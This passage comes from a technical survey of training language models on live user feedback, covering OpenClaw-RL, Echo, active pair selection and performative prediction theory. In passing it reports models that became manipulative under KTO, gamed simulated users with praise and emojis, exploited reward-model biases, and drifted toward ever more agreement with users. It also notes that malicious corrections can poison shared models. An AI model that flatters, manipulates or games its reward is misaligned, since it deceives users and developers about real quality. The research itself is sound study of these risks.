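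Good and bad labels rarely arrive in equal numbers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights $\lambda_D$ for good labels and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones so that $\lambda_Dn_D/(\lambda_Un_U)$ lies between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad labels. With 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, $\lambda_D$ should be between 1.25 and 1.9 times $\lambda_U$. This weighting compensates for the unequal counts but doesn't correct the selection bias in who votes.

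In tests on one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO reached 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 40.0% for DPO. It still reached 50.0% when trained on only one response per prompt. On another dataset, using one response per prompt cut the data by 72%, and the KTO model's answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. The margins of error were nearly four points, so the two methods performed about equally on that test. All these tests used fixed datasets, most of them comparisons that the researchers had split into good and bad halves. When other researchers ran KTO in repeated rounds on feedback from simulated users, it produced manipulative models.

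### OpenClaw-RL: training on the next message

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on a user's own computer. In March 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, described a system that trains the model behind it while people use it. The sequence for one response is as follows:

1. The assistant sends the user's request to a server, where the current policy writes a response.
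2. The user's next message, or the output of a tool that the policy called, reaches the server with the next request. A second model, the judge, reads it together with the response and votes +1, 0 or −1.
3. If the message contains a useful correction, the judge also writes candidate hints of one to three sentences, such as "check the file before editing it".
4. After 16 usable samples, the trainer updates the weights and passes them to the server that writes responses.

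Serving, judging and training run on separate processors, so users don't wait for judging or training to finish. The experiments used two graphics processors for serving, two for judging and four for training. The server also sorts requests so that background jobs, such as tidying the assistant's memory, don't become training data.

The judge is instructed to score any request for a change as −1, even if the answer was good and the user only thought of the change after reading it. Thanks, or moving on to the next task, counts as +1. If the user gives up and closes the program, there is no next message to score, so the system learns nothing.

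The loss at token $i$ adds the two signals together:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=w_{\text{vote}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{vote}}+w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{hint}},$$

with both weights set to 1. The first term is a PPO-style clipped update. Wang and colleagues call it GRPO, but each prompt has only one response, so they use the vote itself as the advantage for every token.

For the second term, the system puts the hint into the prompt and runs the same model again. This hinted copy is the *teacher*. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the original response and gives the probability of each possible next token, now that it has the hint. At each position the system takes the four tokens that the unhinted policy thought most likely, and computes an advantage for each:

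$$A_v=w_v\cdot\operatorname{clip}\big(\log\pi_T(v)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(v),\,-C,\,C\big).$$

The teacher's probability is $\pi_T(v)$, the original one is $\pi_{\text{old}}(v)$, and $w_v$ is the original one rescaled so that the four weights add up to 1. Clipping keeps the gap between $-C$ and $C$, with $C=1$ in the personal-assistant tests. Suppose a user has complained about heavy formatting and the hint asks for plain prose. With invented probabilities, the first token of the answer might look like this:

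| Candidate token | Without hint | With hint | Log gap | Clipped gap | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of bold text | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| "The" | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.81 | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| "So" | 0.15 | 0.40 | +0.98 | +0.98 | +0.15 |
| List number | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.61 | −1.00 | −0.05 |

The loss then applies PPO's limit to each candidate,

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{hint}}=\sum_v\max\big(-A_v\rho_v,\,-A_v\operatorname{clip}(\rho_v,0.8,1.28)\big),\qquad \rho_v=\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(v)},$$

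so that bold text becomes less likely and a plain opening more likely. Without the clip on the gap, the bold token's advantage would be −1.49. Real gaps can be far larger, and a few such tokens could dominate the update. In a related test with tool use, half of the responses hit the length limit by the end of training without the clip, compared with a fifth with it.

The judge writes three hints, and the system keeps the one whose teacher overlaps most with the policy in its likely tokens. At each position in the response, it counts how many of the policy's top four tokens are also in the teacher's top four, then adds up the counts. A vague or misleading hint can pull the teacher towards text the policy would never write, and learning from that is unstable. The rule does favour hints that change little, since a hint that changes nothing would get a perfect count. Even so, with a 32-billion-parameter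 policy, hints helped only when they were selected this way. Votes alone needed 15.8 sessions to reach the target, votes plus selected hints needed 12.5, and votes plus randomly chosen hints needed 16.1.

The users in these tests were not people. A language model, Qwen3-32B, played a student who disliked AI-looking formatting, a teaching assistant who wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher who wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". Each session was one task built on a GSM8K problem. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the assistant's first response met the user's preference three times running, and averaged over five trials with a 4-billion-parameter policy:

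| Method | One model shared by all three users | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored notes) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored notes) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and hints clearly beat using either alone. Hints carry more information, but they exist only where the user corrected something. For a single user, updating the weights was no faster than using Mem0 or Cognee, which keep notes for the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, although these notes lengthen every later prompt.

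The targets were also easy to satisfy superficially. In one published example, the model at first commented only "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it praised nearly every step and added several emojis. The new comment passes the simulated teacher's test, but that test doesn't measure whether the comment would help a pupil.

### Using the user's own words as the hint

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leave out the judge. They put the user's next message $o$ straight into the prompt and compare the probability of each token $a_i$ in the original response with and without it:

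$$A_i=\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x,o,a_{<i})-\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x,a_{<i}).$$

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a yes or no. The model adds an explanation, and the user complains that it should have answered with one word. The explanatory tokens are less likely when the model is given that complaint, so the update discourages them. If the user changes the subject instead, the advantages are close to zero, though occasionally slightly positive.

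They trained several small models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on the other benchmarks rose slightly too. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding prompts. These conversations came from a version of WildChat that other researchers had filtered for feedback. When trained on a random sample instead, Qwen3-8B gained less, and its score on the hard prompts fell slightly. The conversations do provide a useful training signal, but it is modest and depends on the model's ability to interpret complaints.

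Specific criticism can be more useful to a model than general criticism. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the teacher either a correct solution or a critique that followed the model's reasoning step by step. Training with the critique led to scores 5.27 points higher than training with the solution, and 16.11 points higher than GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. The critique changed the tokens where the reasoning failed and left the rest alone. Users seldom write such critiques, which is one reason to have a judge turn their complaints into hints.

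### Learning from experience without a reward

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model play text games without being told the rules, then write down general lessons from whole batches of transcripts. They trained the model to answer, without seeing the lessons, the way it would if it could see them, and then had it play again. The updates need no reward or human rating, and the training server needs only the transcripts.

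The written lessons mattered most. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of levels at first, 18.2% with lessons in its prompt, and 21.4% after training had moved the lessons into its weights. With raw transcripts instead of lessons, it ended at 7.8%. A model also learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's. On Frozen Lake, a maze game, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 31.1% with its own lessons and 22.7% with lessons from a model more than twice its size. Both games are tiny and give immediate, truthful feedback, but a person who wrongly tells an assistant that it made a mistake could put a false lesson into its weights in the same way.

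Echo, which Tencent built for its coding assistant CodeBuddy, learns from finished work. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, record the text before and after the cursor when the assistant makes a suggestion, then wait until the programmer leaves that part of the file. Whatever code then stands in the gap becomes the correct answer. A second model trims it to a reasonable length, and filters remove errors, passwords and malicious code. Training simply makes this code more likely, with the loss

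$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(c_t\mid\text{prefix},\text{suffix},c_{<t}),$$

where $c_t$ is token $t$ of the trimmed code. A rejected suggestion therefore teaches the model what the programmer wanted, whereas a plain −1 only teaches it what to avoid.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, the rate was 37.55%, compared with 25.01% for a model trained only on conventional data. Echo trains the model to recognise when to withhold a suggestion, and withholding uncertain ones can raise the acceptance rate by itself. But the model's share of all code written also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher acceptance rate didn't come only from making fewer suggestions.

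Those gains came while engineers improved the extraction and filtering, mainly using a fixed set of 50,000 samples. The gains are good evidence that programmers' final code is useful training data, but they don't show what frequent updating adds. If a programmer's final code is a hurried workaround, the method also trains the model on it as the correct answer, a risk that Dong and colleagues at Tencent acknowledge.

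### Which step earned the score

Suppose a coding agent takes forty steps and the user rejects the result. A simple policy gradient makes every token in all forty steps less likely, even in the steps that were correct. Working out which steps caused the rejection is the problem of *credit assignment*.

Long failures make it worse if the trainer averages over all the tokens in a batch, because a failed attempt of 4,000 tokens then counts eight times as much as a success of 500. Hu and colleagues average within each attempt so that every attempt counts equally. When they switched one run back to averaging over all tokens, responses grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens within about 150 updates, and 45% of them hit the length limit. Weighting attempts equally prevents this growth, but it still spreads the blame evenly across the tokens in each attempt.

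For agents, OpenClaw-RL has the judge vote on every step and adds the average vote to the final result. In tests with automatic grading, this raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25 on maths with tools and from 0.31 to 0.33 on using a computer's graphical interface, though the second test used tasks from training. The judge sees only what happens immediately after a step, so a file search that runs without error gets +1 even if the agent was searching for the wrong thing.

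Hints and complaints can single out particular tokens, but only when the user knows what went wrong. Dong and colleagues at Tencent list identifying which suggestion shaped the final result as an unsolved problem for work that lasts days or weeks.

### Late replies and stale data

By the time a reaction arrives, the policy may have changed. Trainers call such data *stale*, and the usual correction weights each token by the *importance ratio*

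$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x,a_{<i})}{\mu(a_i\mid x,a_{<i})},$$

where $\mu$ is the version of the model that wrote the response. A token that the current policy would produce twice as often counts double. The system has to save the original probabilities, which public chat logs such as WildChat don't contain.

Correcting each token separately is only approximate, because the text before each token also came from the old version. Multiplying the ratios over the whole response would fix this, but the product can become huge: a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000. Hu and colleagues keep the separate ratios and discard any response whose token probabilities have changed too much on average. After nearly 6,000 updates, a model trained with this filter scored 33.7% on competition maths, versus 30.6% without it. Filtering out single tokens instead made another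 model collapse, because the remaining tokens still followed the removed ones.

Stale data can also look worse than it is. In *DORA* (2026), a system for training while responses are still being written, responses that were one version old passed 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones. But harder problems take longer to answer, so their responses were more likely to span an update. The gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Live feedback probably has the same pattern, because people take longer to react to difficult work. Discarding late reactions would then leave mostly easy tasks to train on.

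Longer delays are more dangerous. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* that stale data can make a policy collapse. Their method, which allows larger changes where the model was uncertain, stayed stable with data up to 30 versions old. Data can also age while it waits for the trainer, so the method in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate* (2026) discards more data when the queue is full, starting with what is effectively most stale.

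All of these tests used automatic grading, but a person may not reply until the next day. By then, a product that updates every five hours could be on its fifth new checkpoint. Importance ratios correct for how often the new policy would give the same response, but not for changes in the person, who may have come to expect more since then.

### Forgetting, and whose model it is

Training on new feedback can erase older abilities. In the Frozen Lake experiments, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether the model could still follow general instructions. This ability barely changed when the model learned from its own responses, but steadily declined when it learned to copy responses that the teacher had written with the lessons in its prompt. The model that copied the teacher also played worse. This favours methods that correct the model's own text, such as OpenClaw-RL, over methods that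 imitate better text from elsewhere.

A system should sometimes forget what it has learned, such as when a user's preferences change. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, then reversed the preference after 250 exchanges. The model soon reversed its behaviour. In a longer test, they introduced three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 exchanges for each, and the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. Neither test covers two people who want opposite things from the same model at the same time.

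A developer can avoid that conflict by training a separate model for each user, but each model then learns from much less data. In the OpenClaw-RL tests, the three users needed 10.3 sessions each with a shared model and 15.0 with separate ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three preferences supported each other. The shared model had also learned from about 31 sessions in total by that point, while each separate model had learned from only 15. Sharing was easy here because one user wanted homework done, one wanted it graded and one wanted comments for the pupil, so the model could infer the right style from the task. If two teachers had wanted opposite styles of comment, the model could not have identified the teacher from the request.

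The choice also affects who is harmed by bad feedback. In a shared model, one person's malicious corrections can change what everyone else gets. Separate models limit the damage to that person's own model, but each one may store its user's private information in its weights, where it is much harder to find and delete than in a list of notes. Wang and colleagues leave both problems unsolved.

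## Theory and tests of what fresh judgements add

Suppose a company can afford 50,000 judgements. It could collect them all on responses from its starting model, or collect them in batches, each on responses from the newest version of the policy. Batches take longer and are harder to run, so they are worthwhile only if they produce a better policy from the same number of judgements. Theory predicts a large advantage for batches when the starting model rarely produces the best responses. Most experiments also favour fresh judgements, but in the recent ones a model made the judgements instead of people. Much of the gain may come from training on the policy's own responses, which a frozen reward model can score without any new judgements.

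### Coverage

Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses are of an unusually good type, such as those that ask about a missing detail before answering. If people compare 100 pairs, they read 200 responses, of which about two will be of the good type, and there is a 13% chance that none will be. Even two examples can give the wrong impression, because if people prefer the good type 80% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it loses at least one of two comparisons. Once an updated policy produces the good type 10% of the time, another 100 pairs will contain about 20 examples.

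A small difference in reward is enough for that update. Raising a probability from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11. With a KL penalty of strength $\eta=0.1$, the optimal policy makes this change when the reward advantage is $0.1\ln 11\approx0.24$.

*Coverage* is how well the responses people judge represent those the best policy would give. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure it with a number $C$, which is higher when coverage is worse. $C$ is the smallest number such that, for every combination of features, its variance among the best policy's responses is at most $C$ times its variance among the judged ones. In the example, suppose the only feature is whether a response is of the good type, and the best policy produces that type half the time. A feature that appears with probability $p$ has variance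 $p(1-p)$, so $C$ is $0.25/0.0099\approx25$ at the start and $0.25/0.09\approx2.8$ after the update.

Public datasets can be a poor match for a policy because other models wrote the responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared how likely each of several models was to write its own response and the dataset's. The model's own response was more likely in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

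Kim and colleagues prove that better coverage compounds: each batch improves the policy, which makes the next batch more informative. They compare the number of judgements needed with a fixed dataset from the starting policy and with fresh batches from each new one:

$$n_{\text{fixed}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{fresh}}\approx\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

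Here $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in the policy's weights, $R$ is the maximum distance between the starting weights and the best ones, and $C$ is the worst coverage within that distance. The formulas leave out constants and minor factors. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, they give 100,000 judgements for the fixed dataset and about 3,900 for fresh batches. Poor coverage increases the number of judgements needed for every further gain in precision with fixed data, but with fresh batches it matters mainly until the policy is close to the best one.

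The theorem covers DPO on simple policies, whose log-probabilities depend linearly on known features. It assumes that the best policy is one of these, that each batch is large enough, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a single unchanging reward, which rules out preferences that shift in response to the model. If the judge's preferences differ from those the developer cares about, the policy converges to what the judge prefers. The figure for fixed data is a worst case, so an ordinary dataset may do much better.

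### Regret and optimism

In these batches, people judge whatever the current policy writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, points out that what the model produces still limits such training. If the good type makes up one response in a million rather than one in a hundred, the first thousand pairs will almost certainly contain none, and the update will have no good response to reinforce. The policy then needs to *explore*, which means trying responses because their quality is uncertain rather than because they look best.

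Researchers studied this problem long before they applied it to language models. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, trace the theory of learning from comparisons to the *dueling bandit* problem. A "bandit" is a slot machine with unknown odds. In the dueling version, a learner picks two options in each round and finds out only which one won. A common way to measure its success is *regret*, the total amount by which its choices fall short of the best one:

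$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big].$$

$J$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises $J$, and $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$. A learner that keeps using a policy whose $J$ is 0.1 below the maximum has a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$ instead, it is around 100 by then, and the average loss per round keeps shrinking.

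One way to keep regret low is *optimism under uncertainty*. The learner estimates a plausible range for how good each option is and picks the one with the highest upper limit. Suppose style A has won 600 of 1,000 comparisons with the product's usual style, and style B has won 8 of 16. The 95% ranges for their win rates are roughly 57–63% for A and 25–75% for B, so the learner tries B. Either B turns out to be good, or the learner soon has enough data to rule it out. If B wins half of another 100 comparisons, its upper limit falls to about 59% and the learner returns to A.

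The opposite rule suits a fixed dataset, because no new votes will correct a bad guess. The cautious choice is A, the option with the highest lower limit. Xiong and colleagues prove that this pessimistic rule works for RLHF on fixed data, to the extent that the data cover the policy one hopes to match.

### Exploration in language models

For live collection, Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main policy is the best guess so far, with the usual KL penalty. The exploring policy writes the other response in each pair. It seeks responses whose reward relative to the main policy's is most uncertain, but it may move away from the main policy only as far as the expected information justifies. Their theorem guarantees that the main policy in at least one round $t$ satisfies

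$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\lesssim\varepsilon\quad\text{after at most about}\quad\frac{d^2}{c^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{comparisons},\qquad c=\frac{1}{2+e^B+e^{-B}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an error in the penalised reward, $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $B$ limits the size of their weights. The guarantee needs no starting dataset with good coverage, but it assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the trainer finds the exact optimum in every round. Nobody can calculate the uncertainty exactly for a large neural network, so developers use rough substitutes, such as pairing responses from two checkpoints or keeping the highest-scoring of several responses.

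Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show why some such mechanism can be necessary. They construct a case with only two possible responses, in which the starting policy hardly ever gives the better one. Ordinary online DPO, which updates after each comparison, can then stay at least 1/8 below the best achievable $J$ for

$$T\le\tfrac12e^{1/(8\eta)}$$

comparisons, with a probability that doesn't shrink as $\eta$ gets smaller. At $\eta=0.01$ that is about 134,000 comparisons, but at $\eta=0.05$ it is only six. The result is a serious warning for developers who want a policy to move far from its starting point, and has little force for those who keep it close.

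Their remedy, called XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\Big(\eta\log\frac{\pi(a_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(a_w\mid x)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(a_l\mid x)}\Big)+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde a_i\mid x_i).$$

The first sum is ordinary DPO, the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's scaled log-probability ratio as the score. In the second, $\tilde a_i$ is a response from the starting model, which supplies one half of every pair. Minimising this term makes the starting model's responses less likely and so moves probability to other responses. In effect, training proceeds as if some of these were better, until the votes in the first sum provide evidence against it. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect.

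Leaving out logarithms of $T$, the guarantee for the best policy found, $\hat\pi$, is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim(V+r_{\max})\,e^{2r_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}}.$$

$T$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, $r_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, and $V$ a limit on how far candidates depart from the starting model. The key quantity, $C_{\text{cov}}$, measures coverage under the best data anyone could collect rather than under the starting model's own responses. In the two-response case it is at most 2, because an even mixture would cover both. The theorem again assumes Bradley–Terry choices, a candidate set that contains the best policy, and exact minimisation of a loss that may have many local minima.

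The factor $e^{2r_{\max}}$ limits the theorem's practical use. It is about 22,000 when $r_{\max}=5$, and offsetting it takes 485 million times as many comparisons because $T$ is under a square root. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) criticises existing guarantees for this kind of exponential dependence. The theorems show that exploration can overcome a poor starting point, but developers can't use them to work out how many labels a real model will need.

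### Choosing which pairs people see

The largest reported saving in labels comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating both the policy and its reward model after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 choices between the starting model's responses.

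For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the system picks the pair with the largest variance between the predictions of the reward model's 100 variants. The variants are small networks that share most of their weights, and each predicts which response will win. If all 100 give a pair even odds, the vote is a coin toss and the system learns nothing from it. If half give the first response a 10% chance of winning and half give it 90%, the average is still 50%, but the vote will show which half is wrong. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

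Frequent updating also required a change to the update rule. The strength of each update was $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that a response beats the other one in its pair. A likely winner with $p=0.7$ gets $+0.2$ and the other response gets $-0.2$. Policies trained this way improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to both values, which makes the winner's gain slightly larger than the loser's loss.

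A simulation made all of these choices. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, scored the two responses, and the simulation drew a winner using the Bradley–Terry formula. The same reward model then measured the result. The simulated judge therefore had stable preferences and made exactly the kind of random error that the learner's reward model assumes. The tenfold saving also reflects the combined effect of frequent updates and the choice of pairs. The thousandfold saving at a million choices is extrapolated from curves that stop at 200,000.

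Choosing comparisons can also fill gaps in a fixed dataset. Suppose ten features affect a user's preferences and the existing data contain almost no information about one of them. If new comparisons are spread evenly across the features, only about a tenth of them help with that one, so a comparison chosen to test it can be as useful as up to ten evenly spread ones. Liu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for $d$ features. In their simulations, they started with a fifth of the data and added 500 chosen comparisons. The gap to the best choice was 57.5% smaller than with 500 random ones.

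*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses past comparisons to decide where the policy should explore. Methods that estimate uncertainty from the current policy's responses can be unreliable when data are scarce, and may stop exploring promising kinds of response too early. Zhang adds a bonus for exploring regions that past data leave uncertain, and reports better results than strong alternatives on several benchmarks.

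### Online and offline training compared

Kim and colleagues also tested their theory on Llama-3-8B, using a reward model to choose the preferred responses. Three passes over a fixed dataset raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%, while three rounds of DPO on fresh responses raised it to 45.4%. But each round added new labels, so this policy received more labels overall, and its win rate after the first round was only 39.8%. The test shows that continuing to collect data works better than reusing old data, but it can't show that each fresh label helps more than an old one.

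Xiong and colleagues did keep the number of labels equal. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 77,000 comparisons, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The online policy saw 25,000 of them at the start and 52,000 over three rounds, in which one response came from the current policy and the other from the starting model. They also trained a reward model on 77,000 fixed comparisons and used it to label the policy's new responses, without consulting the judge again:

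| Training | Judge's labels before training | Judge's labels during training | Average reward | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 77,000 | 0 | 2.15 | 50% |
| New responses, labelled by a frozen reward model | 77,000 | 0 | 2.59 | 63% |
| Online DPO | 25,000 | 52,000 | 2.67 | 67% |

GPT-4, which had supplied none of the labels, compared the online and offline policies on 100 prompts and rated the online policy better on 42 and the offline policy better on 13, with 45 ties. But training with the frozen reward model achieved about 85% of the online policy's gain in reward. Most of the benefit apparently came from training on the policy's own responses, with fresh judgements adding a little more, though this split is rough because the two methods also differ in other ways. The online policy's responses were also somewhat longer, at 263 compared with 241 for offline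 DPO, and reward models often give longer responses higher scores.

Training on new responses can also work less well than training on responses labelled beforehand. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, used the same reward model to label responses before training in one run and during training in another. The offline run improved on the baseline by roughly 0.6, while the online run stayed within 0.2 of it. The paper attributes this difference to the online policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases.

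XPO's exploration bonus has little experimental support so far. Xie and colleagues compared it with ordinary iterated DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using three rounds of about 20,000 prompts and another model's preferences as labels. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and iterated DPO scored 27.3%. They say that repeating a run with a different random seed can change such scores by three to four points.

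In Ziegler's earlier comparison, people supplied the labels and judged the results. Continuing to collect labels gave better results on summaries. Although the model was far weaker than current ones, this finding is still better evidence about human judgements than any of the later tests with simulated judges.

### The cost of exploring, and when it can be avoided

Xiong and colleagues can let the exploring policy write poor responses because their guarantee covers only the main policy. In a live product, users read responses from both policies. In the example of styles A and B, the 100 extra trials of B produced about ten fewer wins than A would have. A product that tested 50 such styles would lose about 500 wins over 5,000 comparisons. Regret adds up losses in reward, so a thousand slightly dull answers can count the same as one piece of dangerous advice, unless the reward penalises the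 dangerous advice heavily enough.

A good dataset reduces the need for such trials. Xiong and colleagues prove that if the starting data already cover the differences between the starting model and the best policy, the second response can come from the starting model. New comparisons still help because they add coverage near the best policy. The researchers consider this setup realistic for large projects, citing Meta's Llama 2, which began with 1.5 million existing comparisons and collected 1.4 million more.

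Kim and colleagues go further and design the offline data in advance. They take half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed mixture of prompts and responses, chosen to give every feature enough data. Two rounds are then enough, no matter how poor the starting policy's coverage is. But finding the mixture requires a calculation over all possible responses to every prompt, which is feasible when the responses come from a short list but not when they are free-form text.

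## Theory of models that shape their own feedback

The guarantees for fresh judgements assume that people's preferences stay fixed while the policy changes. In a live product, the policy can affect its own feedback at three points. It determines which responses people judge, because they can rate only the responses it gives. Those judgements train the reward model, so the policy also influences where the reward model is accurate. Finally, people who use a system for months may come to want something different from it.

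More judgements can correct a reward model that misjudges a new kind of response, but they can't reveal that the system has changed its users, because changed users report their new preferences honestly.

### When retraining settles

Suppose a single number describes how much an assistant agrees with its users. People who have never used it want a level of 1. Once they use it, they get accustomed to what they see and come to want 1 plus half the level the assistant shows them. The developer retrains in every round to match what current users want:

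$$a_{t+1}=1+0.5\,a_t.$$

The level of agreement starts at 0, rises to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and settles at 2. At that point users want exactly the level they get, so a survey would show no problem, although the same people wanted half as much agreement before they used the assistant. With a coefficient of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the level goes to 1, 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4, and keeps rising without limit.

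Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the general theory. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, for example, which makes default likelier. Let $\mathcal D(\theta)$ be the data that result from deploying a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be its loss on a data point $z$. Retraining on the data that the last version produced gives

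$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it minimises $\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$, which accounts for the model's effect on the data.

Whether retraining converges depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the weights move by one unit. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights or the data change. The third number, $\gamma$, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards in any direction. A loss with a positive $\gamma$ is *strongly convex*, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.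 If

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

retraining therefore converges to a single stable point from any start. In the agreement example with squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition says that the coefficient must be below 1.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the data respond abruptly. The outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Users who want more jokes until there are suddenly too many could have the same effect. Taking smaller steps does not always fix this, since *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that gradient descent can fail to converge with any choice of step sizes once $\varepsilon\ge\gamma/\beta$.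 Most later convergence results also assume that the data respond smoothly, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

A stable model need not be a good one. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, a model predicts heads with probability $0.5+\theta$, and the coin then lands heads with probability $0.7+0.2\theta$. The stable model has $\theta=0.25$. It predicts heads with 75% probability, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model has $\theta=0.33$. Its prediction of 83% is too high, since the coin lands heads 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because the higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A developer who minimizes this error has partly improved the model and partly changed the outcome it predicts.

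If the model's influence is weak, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues show that they lie within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. For stronger influence, with $\varepsilon$ between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

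The theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model. Under this assumption, if the assistant stopped agreeing with people, their preferred level would immediately return to 1. Real users may keep the habit, in which case the data would also depend on the order in which they used the versions.

### Which responses people judge

A policy can drift even if nobody's preferences change. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses a response's win rate as its reward. For one prompt, the trained policy is

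$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{w(a)/\eta},$$

where $w(a)$ is the share of comparisons that response $a$ wins against the responses in the data, and $\eta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty.

A response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. If nearly all the data are comparisons with C, then B has the higher win rate and training favours B, even though people prefer A to both B and C more often than not. The feedback loop helps in this case, because the next policy mostly writes B, so the next comparisons are mostly against B. A wins 55% of those, while B wins only 50% against itself.

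Chen and colleagues then run the loop with two parameters. $\alpha$ is how closely the reference policy follows the latest checkpoint. At 0 the original reference is kept, and at 1 the latest checkpoint replaces it every round. $\lambda$ is the share of judged responses that come from the latest policy. They find two kinds of problem.

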